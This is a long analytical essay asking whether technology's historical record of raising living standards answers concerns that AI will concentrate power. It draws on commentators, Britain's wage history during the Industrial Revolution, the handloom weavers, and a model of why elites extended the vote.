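# Does the record of technology raising living standards answer worries about AI concentrating power?

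## The argument and what it claims

The prosperity argument is a reply to the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will put great power into few hands. Its claim is that this concentration of power does not matter, because technology has made most people better off and will do so again. Investors, columnists and technology analysts have made versions of the argument since at least 2023. Michael McKenna (2026), a contributing editor of The Washington Times, gave one of the plainest in a column of 13 May.

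McKenna expects AI to make those who control the new economy "very rich and very powerful", and thinks the winners from every earlier invention were too. But he asks "who really cares whether other people get rich", since he thinks the real question is whether everyone will be better off. He finds history clear on this, and concludes that farming, iron, movable type, steam engines, vaccines, computers and other innovations each "made life better for all of us", regardless of who grew rich and powerful from them. He allows that some took a generation or two to have much effect.

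He expects the owners to be rich and powerful, but asks only who minds that they are rich. People can agree that a neighbour's fortune is none of their business and still object to the neighbour deciding where they live.

McKenna also argues that the record must be good because people would not have adopted these advances if they had not improved life for everyone. But adoption shows only that whoever made the decision expected to gain. A mill owner installs a power loom because the owner expects to profit, and the hand weaver has no say. Weapons, which are on McKenna's list, spread because armies want them, whatever they do to the people they are used against. So the argument has to rest on what happened to most people's lives.

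Other writers make the same case about tycoons rather than inventions. Stephen Moore, a former adviser to Donald Trump, wrote in The Washington Times in March 2026 that Rockefeller, Gates and Bezos had enriched everybody, and that each billion dollars Elon Musk earns leaves the rest of society $20 billion richer. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom McKenna cites, argues similarly in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire* (Faster, Please!) that if AI and robots produce more trillionaires by becoming cheaper and more capable, "everyone gains". Both rely on the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a few percent of the value they create. That estimate concerns how money is distributed and has no bearing on who gets to make decisions.

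Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published a longer version in 2023. He credits human intelligence with raising living standards "10,000X over the last 4,000 years" (far above economic historians' usual estimates, though his argument doesn't depend on the number), and he says every major technology has brought more jobs at higher wages. To the fear that AI's owners will take everything, he replies that an owner earns most by selling to as many people as possible. Companies therefore cut prices until everyone has the product, and customers "capture most of the generated value". He says this requires the companies to operate in a free market. He thinks that even if AI replaced all existing work, it would push prices towards zero and create so much new demand that entrepreneurs would hire again.

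Ben Thompson made a version of the argument in January 2026 in *AI and the Human Condition*, an essay for Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. He was responding to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published a few days earlier by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argued that once machines can do all work, nearly all income will go to their owners, and that inequality will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily. Thompson replied that machines able to do everything could supply everyone with everything, and asked whether it matters who owns the robots "if every material desire is already met". He attributed the remaining worry to envy, since people judge their lives by comparison with others.

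That is a fair description of some complaints about inequality, but Thompson passes over a remark in the essay he was answering. Trammell and Patel briefly note there that highly concentrated ownership of capital would bring "a worrisome concentration of political and military power". Thompson also doubts that AI so capable would stay under human control, or under property law as people understood it in 2025. This doubt weakens Trammell and Patel's forecast but gives little support to his own, because if the rules of ownership collapse, somebody still has to ensure that everyone's desires are met.

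### Three premises

Put in order, the argument has three premises:

1. Past major technologies left most people better off, whoever grew rich and powerful from them.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
3. If most people end up better off, it matters little who holds power.

Premises 1 and 2 together lead to the forecast that AI will leave most people better off. Premise 3 makes that forecast a reason not to worry about AI concentrating power.

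Economic history can test premise 1 directly. Premise 2 is harder to test, because "the ways that matter" are whichever ones caused the earlier gains to spread. If wages rose because employers needed workers to run their machines, AI resembles the steam engine only as long as employers still need workers. Trammell and Patel give the example of hammers, which lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so having more hammers has raised workers' pay. A robot that needs no workers removes this reason for pay to rise. Thompson responds with the example of farming, which occupied 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 percent two centuries later. The people who left the land found much better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Both sides accept the same history but disagree about whether its causes will still operate.

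Premise 3 is a different sort of claim because it is partly a judgement about what is worth caring about, which no data on wages or life expectancy could confirm or refute. McKenna and Thompson barely defend it. It can seem too obvious to need defending when we consider only how much money other people have.

### Living standards, inequality and power

Living standards are what people can consume and how well they live, usually measured by real income, health, lifespan and leisure. Economic inequality is unequal income or wealth. Power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions that bind many others, who cannot effectively refuse or contest those decisions or remove the people who make them. These often occur together, and wealth can buy power, but each can occur without the others.

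Denmark has high living standards, fairly equal incomes by world standards and voters who regularly replace their governments. South Africa has had extreme economic inequality without high living standards or concentrated power. Trammell and Patel give its Gini coefficient for income in 2014 as 0.63, the highest on record for any country (the coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it). Many South Africans were poor, but voters freely elected the parliament that year, and in 2024 they ended the governing party's three-decade majority. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had concentrated power without high living standards or great economic inequality. The regime abolished money and private property, which left little wealth to be divided unequally, and a small leadership decided who lived. It murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979,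 according to *Extreme power concentration*, a study of the AI problem by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

At least one head of an AI company separates inequality from power in the same way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats economic concentration of power as a separate problem from job losses and from "economic inequality per se". He has no objection to people making a lot of money, but he fears fortunes so large that a small group effectively controls government policy, while ordinary citizens have no influence because they have lost their economic leverage. People have leverage when they can make the powerful heed them by withholding, or threatening to withhold, work, taxes, military service, votes or obedience. In Amodei's account, democracy ultimately depends on the fact that the economy cannot run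 without the population as a whole.

Amodei thinks the process may have begun. He writes that John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2 percent of US national output, which would be some $600 billion today, and that Musk already had about $700 billion. Musk's fortune passed a trillion dollars later in 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX went public. But a fortune is at best a rough guide to how many decisions its owner can impose on others.

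80,000 Hours defines power as extremely concentrated when a small number of people can make all of the important decisions about the future. The definition doesn't mention money. Nobody is close to having that much power now. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1 percent, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

The same organisation, which ranks this among the most pressing problems in the world, accepts much of the prosperity argument. It says AI might create so much wealth that most people would live in better material conditions than the richest do today, even with power in very few hands, "if the powerful chose to allow it". The two sides can therefore agree about how rich AI could make people, so evidence that AI can produce abundance will not settle their dispute.

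In January 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander told anxious Silicon Valley professionals that "you'll be fine" even if oligarchs captured the future, since the worst they could expect was owning a moon in some rich man's galaxy. After readers objected, he gave the arithmetic in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million, and people who own nothing need only 1 percent of total wealth to live as well as they do now. Americans already redistribute about 25 percent of income through government and another 2 percent through charity. Alexander offers these figures only as an answer to the fear of poverty. In the same note he calls rule by a tiny technological oligarchy a serious concern, one "more about democracy, freedom, inequality, and the meaning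 of life" than about anyone being poor.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer on AI, worries less than most about inequality. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people own galaxies, provided the political order is stable. The objection he takes seriously in *Dos Capital* is that "sufficient wealth soon becomes power".

### How strong a conclusion

Some people who argue from prosperity hold that power is irrelevant, others that it matters but the gains outweigh it, and others that AI will not concentrate power.

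The claim that power is irrelevant needs all three premises, with premise 3 at full strength. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours describes what that would require. Some people value a share in political power only as a means, for instance as protection against tyranny. If they are right, and if a benevolent dictator could permanently guarantee everyone a high level of welfare, then a share in political power would have no further value. Both conditions are demanding, since the first depends on a philosophical thesis about what power is good for and the second requires a guarantee that no ruler in history has been able to give. McKenna's wording comes nearest to this position, although he may not hold it, since his question mentions only riches.

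The Economist argues that the gains outweigh the harm. In *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (April 2026), it admitted that it is "unnerving that so few men wield such awesome power", but argued that "prosperity requires tycoons", because inventions reach the mass market only when someone like Henry Ford brings them there. This position can rely on a weaker version of premise 3, that losing power is a real harm but a smaller one than the gain. It also needs an unlisted premise, that people cannot have the gains without the concentration of power. If a society could get the same medicines and cheap goods with power more widely spread, it would have no reason to accept the harm, however large the gains.

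The Economist's own history raises that possibility. It ranked the five leading figures in each of 11 waves of American technology by their companies' revenue, employment and market value, and by their control of the company and personal wealth. Ford came first, ahead of the richer Rockefeller, partly because his firm employed about 0.15 percent of the American population in 1925. But the article also describes how governments curbed such men from the early twentieth century on. The Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to be split into 34 companies in 1911, and Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly so that the country would not again depend on the banker J. P. Morgan in a crisis. Americans kept getting richer afterwards, so the record is reassuring only about tycoons whom governments restrain.

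Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all rank in the bottom half, in part because AI laboratories employ so few people. 80,000 Hours draws the opposite conclusion from the small workforce. The Manhattan Project needed 130,000 people at its peak, and someone who can carry out a large project with few people does not have to persuade many others that it is worth doing.

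A more futuristic version of the outweighing view appears in the epilogue to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the arrival of very capable AI goes well. Existing wealth turns into permanent ownership of resources in space, and the epilogue treats a permanent underclass, rich by the standards of 2026, as tolerable because the overall outcome is wonderful. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, disputes this. Its author would take that future over nearly all the alternatives but argues that this doesn't make it acceptable, since permanent inequality would be a policy choice. Governments could, for example, forbid people to sell their share of space resources. When Russians received freely tradable vouchers for state companies after the Soviet collapse, most sold them cheaply, and control of the companies passed to a few people within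 a decade.

Andreessen and Pethokoukis expect no concentration at all. Pethokoukis calls it the "Blade Runner Fallacy" to assume that advanced technology mainly entrenches elites, when cars, air travel and smartphones all began as luxuries and became widely available. Their argument doesn't depend on premise 3, because there would be no great concentration of power to be indifferent to. It depends instead on premise 2, which requires that AI spread as cars and phones did and, separately, that widespread use of a product disperse control over it. This position is incompatible with McKenna's, since he expects the owners to be very powerful and tells readers not to mind.

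Andreessen cares a great deal about who controls AI. He thinks AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world" and objects to a small, isolated group deciding what it may say. He calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk because, he says, the Communist Party wants to use the technology to control its population.

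## What the record shows about living standards

The evidence for premise 1, that past technologies left most people better off, is very strong over the whole world and two centuries. In 1820 the average person lived on a little over $1,100 a year in 2011 dollars. By 2022 the figure was nearly $17,000, according to the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes at the University of Groningen. Life expectancy at birth was below 30 years in 1800 and is now about 73. More than 40% of children born in 1800 died before age five, and the United Nations estimates the 2023 rate at under 4%. The economic historian Michail Moatsos estimates that about three-quarters of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 1820, unable to afford basic food, heating and shelter. By 2018 about a tenth did, partly because of China's growth since 1978.

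Historians had to guess at much of the early data, because few countries counted deaths in 1800 and a peasant who ate what he grew left no record of an income. But the errors would have to be enormous to cancel out changes of this size. The rich gained too. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would now cure.

Average income can mislead because a few very rich people pull it up. Average life expectancy is much harder to distort because human lifespans are limited, so it can't more than double unless a great many people live longer. The figures for child deaths and extreme poverty are counts of people, so a few extreme cases can't distort them either. It is therefore fair to say that most people gained, at least on this scale.

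Andreessen's claim that human intelligence has raised living standards "10,000X over the last 4,000 years" doesn't fit these series. If Americans were 10,000 times richer than their distant ancestors, those ancestors would have lived on about $6 a year. Bare subsistence costs roughly $700 a year in the same dollars, and no society can have averaged much less for long. The average person today has perhaps 25 times the income of someone on the edge of survival, and the average American about 80 times.

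Some individual goods have seen gains that large. The Yale economist William Nordhaus calculated in 1996 that an hour's work bought about 350,000 times as much artificial light in 1992 as in ancient Babylon. Income series probably miss part of such gains, because statisticians struggle to price new kinds of goods. But food and housing have improved far less than lighting.

The 4,000-year span is as misleading as the multiple, because nearly all of the rise came after 1800. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) himself quotes the writer Marian Tupy, who calls progress before the eighteenth century "painfully slow". Farming and iron, both on McKenna's list in The Washington Times, mostly let more people live at about the same standard. Skeletons from many early farming villages are shorter and have more signs of disease than those of earlier foragers.

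Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has the best-known explanation of the change. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, so they could improve it by trial and error only up to a point. In eighteenth-century Europe, people who studied nature and people who made things began to share what they knew, so that one invention helped to produce the next. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020) writes in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that, as a result, innovation "did not run into diminishing returns and fizzle out". If Mokyr is right, there's good reason to expect technical progress to continue. But the relevant record is then about two centuries long, and the technologies in it belong to a single run of growth, so their successes can't be counted as independent trials.

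### What innovators kept

Moore and Pethokoukis rely on a 2004 estimate by Nordhaus that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and came to the same conclusion.

Suppose a firm finds a way to make a $10 product for $9. If it can keep the method to itself, it can go on charging nearly $10 and keep the difference. If rivals copy the method, competition pushes the price towards $9 and buyers get the dollar. If innovators kept much of the value they created, national statistics would show profits rising and prices falling by less than costs when productivity grew quickly.

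Nordhaus wrote equations for this relation and applied them to data on American business outside farming. He estimated that innovators at first kept around 7 percent of the gain, and judged that they then lost about a fifth of that advantage each year as others imitated or overtook them. In the example, the firm keeps 7 cents of the dollar in the first year and less than a cent after ten years, while the cost saving continues. Over the whole life of an innovation, with later years discounted, the innovator's share is 2.2 percent. Andreessen rounds this to 2 percent and calls market innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

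The estimate is good evidence that innovators' fortunes are small compared with the total gain, but it doesn't show how everyone else shared the rest. The 98 percent lumps together a weaver who lost his living and a shopper who saved money on shirts. The estimate is also an average for postwar American business, in which patents expired and competitors could usually copy a good idea. The low figure depends on innovators losing their advantage quickly, so a company that could keep imitators out for longer would keep more of the gain.

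### British wages from 1770 to 1860

Britain industrialised first, and its workers waited decades before their wages grew as fast as their output. *Engels' pause*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009), compares output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and the real wage by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book, around the time their wages were starting to catch up.

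Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. New methods let each worker produce more, but only if somebody paid for the mills, machines, housing and roads. Capital and workers could not easily replace each other. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily they can, at about 0.2. If it were 1, labour and capital would keep constant shares of income as the amount of capital changed. Because it is below 1, whichever becomes scarcer gains a larger share.

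When technical progress sped up after 1800, capital became scarce relative to demand. The profit rate rose from near 10 percent a year to more than 20, while the share of national income that went to labour fell from about 60 percent to about half. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. Investment therefore rose with profits, from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. By mid-century this investment had supplied enough capital for the new methods, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

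Allen tested the explanation by changing one thing at a time in a mathematical model of the economy. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he removed the population boom, wages kept up with output almost from the start, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many new workers.

On this account, inequality was useful for a time. Allen argues that wages could not have kept pace with productivity, because the country needed the owners' savings for investment. This may be the best economic defence of letting the early gains go to the rich. It assumes that nobody else could have done the saving, but governments can also tax and build. Allen's model does not include a government.

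Crafts thinks the pause was much milder than Allen claimed. He first corrects Allen's arithmetic. Allen's own sources imply that output per worker rose by 39 percent between 1780 and 1840, and more recent data support that figure. The 12 percent rise in wages comes from the historian Charles Feinstein. Allen's preferred price index gives 18 percent, and estimates by Gregory Clark and by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf are far higher.

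| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

Feinstein, Allen and Clark largely agree about how many shillings workers earned but disagree about what those shillings bought, especially after 1815. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) trace much of the disagreement to how bread was treated. In 2005 Clark assumed that bread took up 18.5 percent of a working family's budget, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Allen put bread and flour at 28.5 percent. Clark later raised his figure, but he still inferred the price of bread from the price of wheat. Allen used the shop price of a standard loaf, whose quality the law defined.

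These choices greatly affect the estimates. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 51 percent according to Clark, 25 percent according to Allen and 21 percent according to Feinstein. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen because he relies more on prices people actually paid. Even in Clark's figures, wages rose little, if at all, until well into the 1810s.

Crafts raises a separate problem about which prices to use. Dividing a worker's pay by the cost of the things he bought shows whether he could live better, but to find out whether employers were keeping more of what he produced, we should divide his pay by the price of the things he made. Labour's share is the wage bill divided by national income, or *wL*/*pY*, where *w* is the wage, *L* the number of workers, *Y* the country's output and *p* the price of that output. This equals (*w*/*p*) divided by (*Y*/*L*), the wage relative to output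 per worker. The price *p* covers everything the country produced, including the cotton cloth it sold abroad. Allen had no good series for that price in 2009, so he used the cost of living.

With the newer data, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by 43.9 percent between 1770 and 1840. Wages rose by 39.8 percent measured against the price of output, but by only 27.1 percent measured against the cost of living. Workers were producing goods such as cloth, which was getting cheaper much faster than the food and housing on which they spent most of their pay. Foreign customers also received part of the benefit, as the quantity of imports Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840.

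Crafts estimates that labour's share was 61 percent in 1770, fell to about 56 percent in 1800 and had returned to 60 percent by 1860. Allen estimates that it had fallen to 44 percent by 1860. Crafts agrees that the share of profits rose a great deal, from 17 to 31 percent, but in his account this came at the expense of landlords, as the share of rent fell from 22 to under 9 percent.

If workers weren't losing out to capitalists, their wages must have grown slowly because productivity did. Crafts finds that the great inventions had little effect at first on an economy in which most people still worked in traditional ways. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution was largest after 1850, 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his engine.

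Crafts also points out that living standards might otherwise have been much worse. Population growth tripled after 1770, to more than 1 percent a year. He calculates that if the economy had responded as it had in earlier centuries, the extra people would have reduced real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, real wages rose by nearly 12 percent. This supports premise 1 in a way that before-and-after comparisons miss, because machines can leave people better off than they would otherwise have been even if their pay barely changes.

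Still, Allen and Crafts agree that ordinary workers' purchasing power grew by less than half a percent a year for about two generations. Some of that growth may have come from longer hours, since Allen notes that the working year probably lengthened and he did not adjust for it. Andreessen says that technology drives wages up and that "we have 300 years of history that prove it". But the effect was hard to detect for a good part of those 300 years in the country that first used the new machines.

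Crafts wrote partly in response to people who use Engels' pause as a warning about AI. He concludes that it isn't an example of rapid technical change badly damaging labour's share of income. He's right that we can learn little about a fast revolution from a slow one. But this also makes Britain's eventual success less reassuring, because early industrial workers never faced a technology that raised productivity quickly across the whole economy.

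### The handloom weavers

Figures for the whole economy don't show what happened in particular trades. Britain's cotton weavers worked by hand, mostly at home, and spinning machines at first made them prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, but 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who could charge well. Acemoglu and Johnson cite accounts of weavers earning 40 shillings for a four-day week in the 1780s and 1790s. Many former spinners became weavers.

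Weavers' pay then collapsed, from an average of 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. By the 1830s weavers were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, to earn far less than they had in their four-day weeks.

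Cotton was the country's most successful industry, growing from about 1 percent of national output in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13. Yet average pay across the industry, including both factory workers and handloom weavers, fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 108 in 1820. Factory workers earned almost the same in 1820 as in 1806, about 10 shillings, although prices had risen.

Most weavers had no better work to move to. There were 240,000 of them in 1820, when cotton factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving and no other trade nearby was growing fast enough to take the rest. Many also disliked the factories. A man at his own loom could decide when to start, stop and eat with his family, while a factory hand worked to the owner's timetable. Real wage figures don't measure that loss of control.

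Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a May 2026 summary of their research from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, dates the loom's spread throughout Britain to between 1800 and 1820. But their own figures suggest that the loom explains only part of the decline. Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, and the rates that weavers received for muslin cloth in Bolton had been falling since 1800. Much of the early decline probably came from overcrowding. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. The power loom spread quickly in the 1820s and removed any prospect that pay would recover.

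Once power looms came into use, pay no longer rose with output. By the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver working at home. Andreessen argues that technology raises wages because it raises productivity and wages depend on workers' marginal productivity. But marginal productivity is the value that one more worker adds, and it can fall while average output per worker rises. The power loom greatly increased the industry's output of cloth per worker, but it made an additional handloom weaver worth very little.

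David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first shared Andreessen's confidence. In 1819 he told his fellow members of Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poverty at the time.

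### Health in the industrial towns

Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and the city didn't build sewers or supply clean water fast enough. In parts of the city, 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Cholera and typhoid broke out repeatedly, and Acemoglu and Johnson report that death rates in the textile towns around Manchester rose from the 1820s. William Farr, the government's statistician, calculated from 1841 records that a baby born in Liverpool could expect to live 26 years, compared with 45 in rural Surrey. Mokyr, though optimistic about innovation, thinks living conditions in the cities may have worsened until at least the 1850s.

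Heights are another clue, because children who are often hungry or ill grow less. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used the records of British military recruits to find that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born around 1820. Most recruits were volunteers, which weakens this evidence but doesn't affect the death rates. As civilian jobs improved, the army may have had to accept poorer and shorter men, which would lower the average height in its records even if the population as a whole was growing taller.

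### From the record to premise 1

McKenna allows for a wait of a generation or two, but in Britain much of a generation lived and died during that wait. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 was about 50 when real wages across the economy began their steady rise. Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth wrote in 2015 that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect productivity gains. So premise 1 is clearly true if it compares the British of 1780 with the British of 1900, but doubtful if it means that most people who lived through the change gained from it.

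Someone who cares equally about all generations might accept what the weavers went through, since later generations were larger and gained enormously. Probably few people today wish that the Industrial Revolution had never happened. But the country could have industrialized and still supported the weavers, because its growing wealth meant it could afford to. The weavers petitioned Parliament for help for years and received almost none.

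Long waits have also occurred more recently. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the real wages of less educated American workers have fallen significantly since 1980, while average income has risen a great deal. Some people are still waiting for technologies more than a century old. Electricity is on McKenna's list, and more than 600 million people had none in 2023.

A second difficulty is that technology was only one cause of rising living standards. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared income and life expectancy across countries. He found that people in the 1960s lived much longer than people with the same income had in the 1930s, and estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the gain between those decades. Much of the rest came from vaccines, insecticides, antibiotics and better hygiene. These are mostly technologies too, so this does not count against premise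 1. But public health services often delivered them, and people who couldn't have paid for them benefited.

Smallpox is the clearest example. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, yet the disease killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The vaccine was indispensable, but smallpox disappeared more than 180 years after Jenner's test, and only after governments and the World Health Organization ran a campaign to find every remaining outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Similarly, engineers in the industrial towns knew how to build sewers well before councils had the money and legal powers to build enough of them.

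The lists of beneficial technologies that McKenna and Andreessen give are weaker evidence than the long-run series. Andreessen's list presents the Green Revolution as the solution to starvation, electric light as the solution to darkness, and vaccines as the solution to pandemics. Both writers chose their examples knowing how each technology had turned out. They left out leaded petrol, which damaged children's brains for most of a century, and asbestos, which still kills people who worked with it decades ago. A list of harmful inventions could be just as long, and neither kind of list proves much about the next invention.

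The series for income and lifespan avoid this problem because they include the effects of everything people adopted, good and bad. They support the claim that technology as a whole has been very good for people, but not McKenna's stronger claim that each technology has been. He needs the stronger claim for the record to count as evidence that AI in particular will be good. The series also don't show how much luck was involved. The good figures for life expectancy since 1945, for instance, depend on nobody having started a nuclear war.

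McKenna's inference that whatever people adopt must benefit everyone would close this gap if it were sound. It is strongest when people buy things for themselves. Someone who buys a washing machine presumably expects it to be worth more than its price, and millions of repeat purchases are good evidence that it is. Andreessen makes the same point about markets in general, arguing that a sale happens only if both buyer and seller benefit.

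A sale can harm people who are neither buyer nor seller, as the power loom harmed the weavers. Drivers bought leaded petrol because it made engines run better, and the exhaust harmed children who breathed it. Enslaved Americans could not refuse the cotton gin. Even the people who adopt a technology may end up worse off. When a country builds a new weapon because its rival has built one, both can end up poorer and no safer.

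English farm labourers tried to reverse one such decision by smashing threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32. Farmers had been buying the machines, which separated grain from straw and did away with work that many labourers depended on in winter. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, whose research Crafts cites, found that the riots were a response to the spread of the machines. Their spread depended on which group got to decide, because the farmers had no reason to count the labourers' lost wages and the labourers had little reason to care whether the machines would one day make bread cheaper.

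## Why the gains from past technologies spread

In Britain, output per worker grew for about two generations before most workers' purchasing power grew much, so higher productivity can't by itself explain why ordinary people eventually gained. One explanation is that markets passed the gains on, because employers had to outbid each other for workers and sellers had to undercut each other for customers. The other is that strikes, riots, organising and voting forced owners and governments to share the gains. Most accounts include both, but the balance matters for premise 2 because a new technology could weaken one force and leave the other intact.

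### Competition for workers and customers

Suppose that with a new machine, one more worker adds 30 shillings a week to a mill's income. If mill hands earn 15 shillings, a second owner can profit by offering 18, and a third by offering 21. The bidding stops only when the wage gets close to 30. This can happen even if no owner is generous or afraid, as long as workers are free to change employers, owners don't agree to hold wages down, and there isn't a crowd of unemployed people willing to work for 15. The handloom weavers' pay collapsed partly because there was such a crowd.

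Price competition also benefits people who will never work in a mill. In Nordhaus's account, it passes most of an innovation's value to buyers, though buyers still need an income.

The timing of British wage growth favours the market explanation. Real wages began their steady rise around 1840, when very few workers could vote. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) puts the electorate after the Reform Act of 1832 at 813,000, which left about 23 million people without a vote. Parliament did not give the vote to large numbers of urban workers until 1867, or to farm labourers until 1884. Working-class votes therefore can't explain the first decades of rising pay. Allen's explanation, that investment eventually supplied enough capital for the new methods, fits this timing because it doesn't depend on workers having the vote.

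Economists have also offered market explanations for the later fall in inequality. Jeffrey Williamson argued that technical change came to raise wages relative to income from capital, and Peter Lindert argued that land rents became less important. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, the rich save so much that interest rates fall until poorer people can afford to borrow and invest, which lets them catch up.

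### Power and Progress

Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Power and Progress*, deny that competition spreads the gains automatically. They survey a thousand years of technology and argue that the results depended on who decided how to use new machines and whether anyone could resist those decisions. But they accept that technology has raised living standards over the long run. Dizikes (2023), in *New book asks whether the benefits of AI will be shared widely*, quotes them as writing that "we are greatly better off than our ancestors" and that scientific and technical progress is a vital part of the reason.

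Acemoglu and Johnson think four things are needed for prosperity to spread. Machines that take over some tasks must also create new tasks for workers, or employers will have little reason to bid for labour. Workers need a "countervailing power", such as a trade union, that can bargain with owners. They also need political representation. Finally, governments need to be able to regulate business, for instance by restraining monopolies and taxing profits to pay for schools and health care.

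Their favourite example is Henry Ford. His electrified assembly lines replaced some handwork, but cheap cars created jobs in making parts and in everything people used cars for. American factories were producing two to three million cars a year in the 1920s. Because employers needed so many workers, unions found it easier to organise, and they won higher wages and safer conditions, though Ford held out against the car workers' union until 1941. In this account, market demand and workers' power are complementary explanations, because a labour shortage makes employers take strike threats seriously.

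Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, harshly reviewed Acemoglu and Johnson's book in *Economists Being Economists* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). Acemoglu and Johnson call choice the most important thing about technology, and repeat that none of what happened was inevitable. Sarewitz replies that this is a truism and doesn't show that any particular alternative was possible. He points out that in the book's own examples, firms adopt technologies that are good for workers when labour is scarce and workers are politically strong, so the firms have no choice. He also criticises the book for ignoring research, going back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, on how bursts of innovation in linked industries raise the demand for labour.

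His point about choice seems right, but it weakens the book's rhetoric more than its historical account. If firms share gains only when forced to, it matters even more to know what forces them.

The period since 1980 is harder for the book to explain. Acemoglu and Johnson say that American businesses adopted the view that shareholders come first, and squeezed workers as a result. But the less educated workers whose real wages fell could vote throughout, so the vote was evidently not enough to protect their pay, at least once unions had weakened. Many labour economists put more weight on the market, arguing that demand for educated workers grew faster than supply.

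### Why a vote can be worth more than a promise

In the nineteenth century, a rich minority held power in most Western countries. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich let the poor vote, even though they could expect poor voters to tax them, because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises.

In their mathematical model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years the poor can't revolt successfully, but occasionally an event such as a slump or a lost war gives them the chance, although a revolution would destroy part of the country's wealth. In such a year the rich first choose whether to keep power and hand over some money or to extend the vote. The poor then decide whether to revolt. The rich can transfer only a limited amount in one year, because very high taxes would lead people to hide their economic activity from the tax collector.

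In quiet years the rich pay nothing, since nobody can make them. The poor know this, so when the rich promise to be generous from now on, the poor expect the money to stop as soon as the danger passes. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when whoever makes it can later break it without consequences.

A simple example shows how the frequency of threats matters. Suppose a revolt is worth 30 to the poor, counting all its future benefits, and the most the rich can transfer is worth 10 a year. The poor value next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, the year after's at 0.81, and so on (this 0.9 is the discount factor). A new threat arises each year with probability *q*. If the rich pay only in threat years, their promise is worth

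10 + 10*q*(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 10 + 90*q*

because the series in brackets adds up to 9. If threats are rare, with *q* = 0.1, the promise is worth 19 and the poor prefer to revolt. If *q* = 0.3, it is worth 37 and they accept. The dividing line is at *q* = 2/9, or about one threat every four and a half years.

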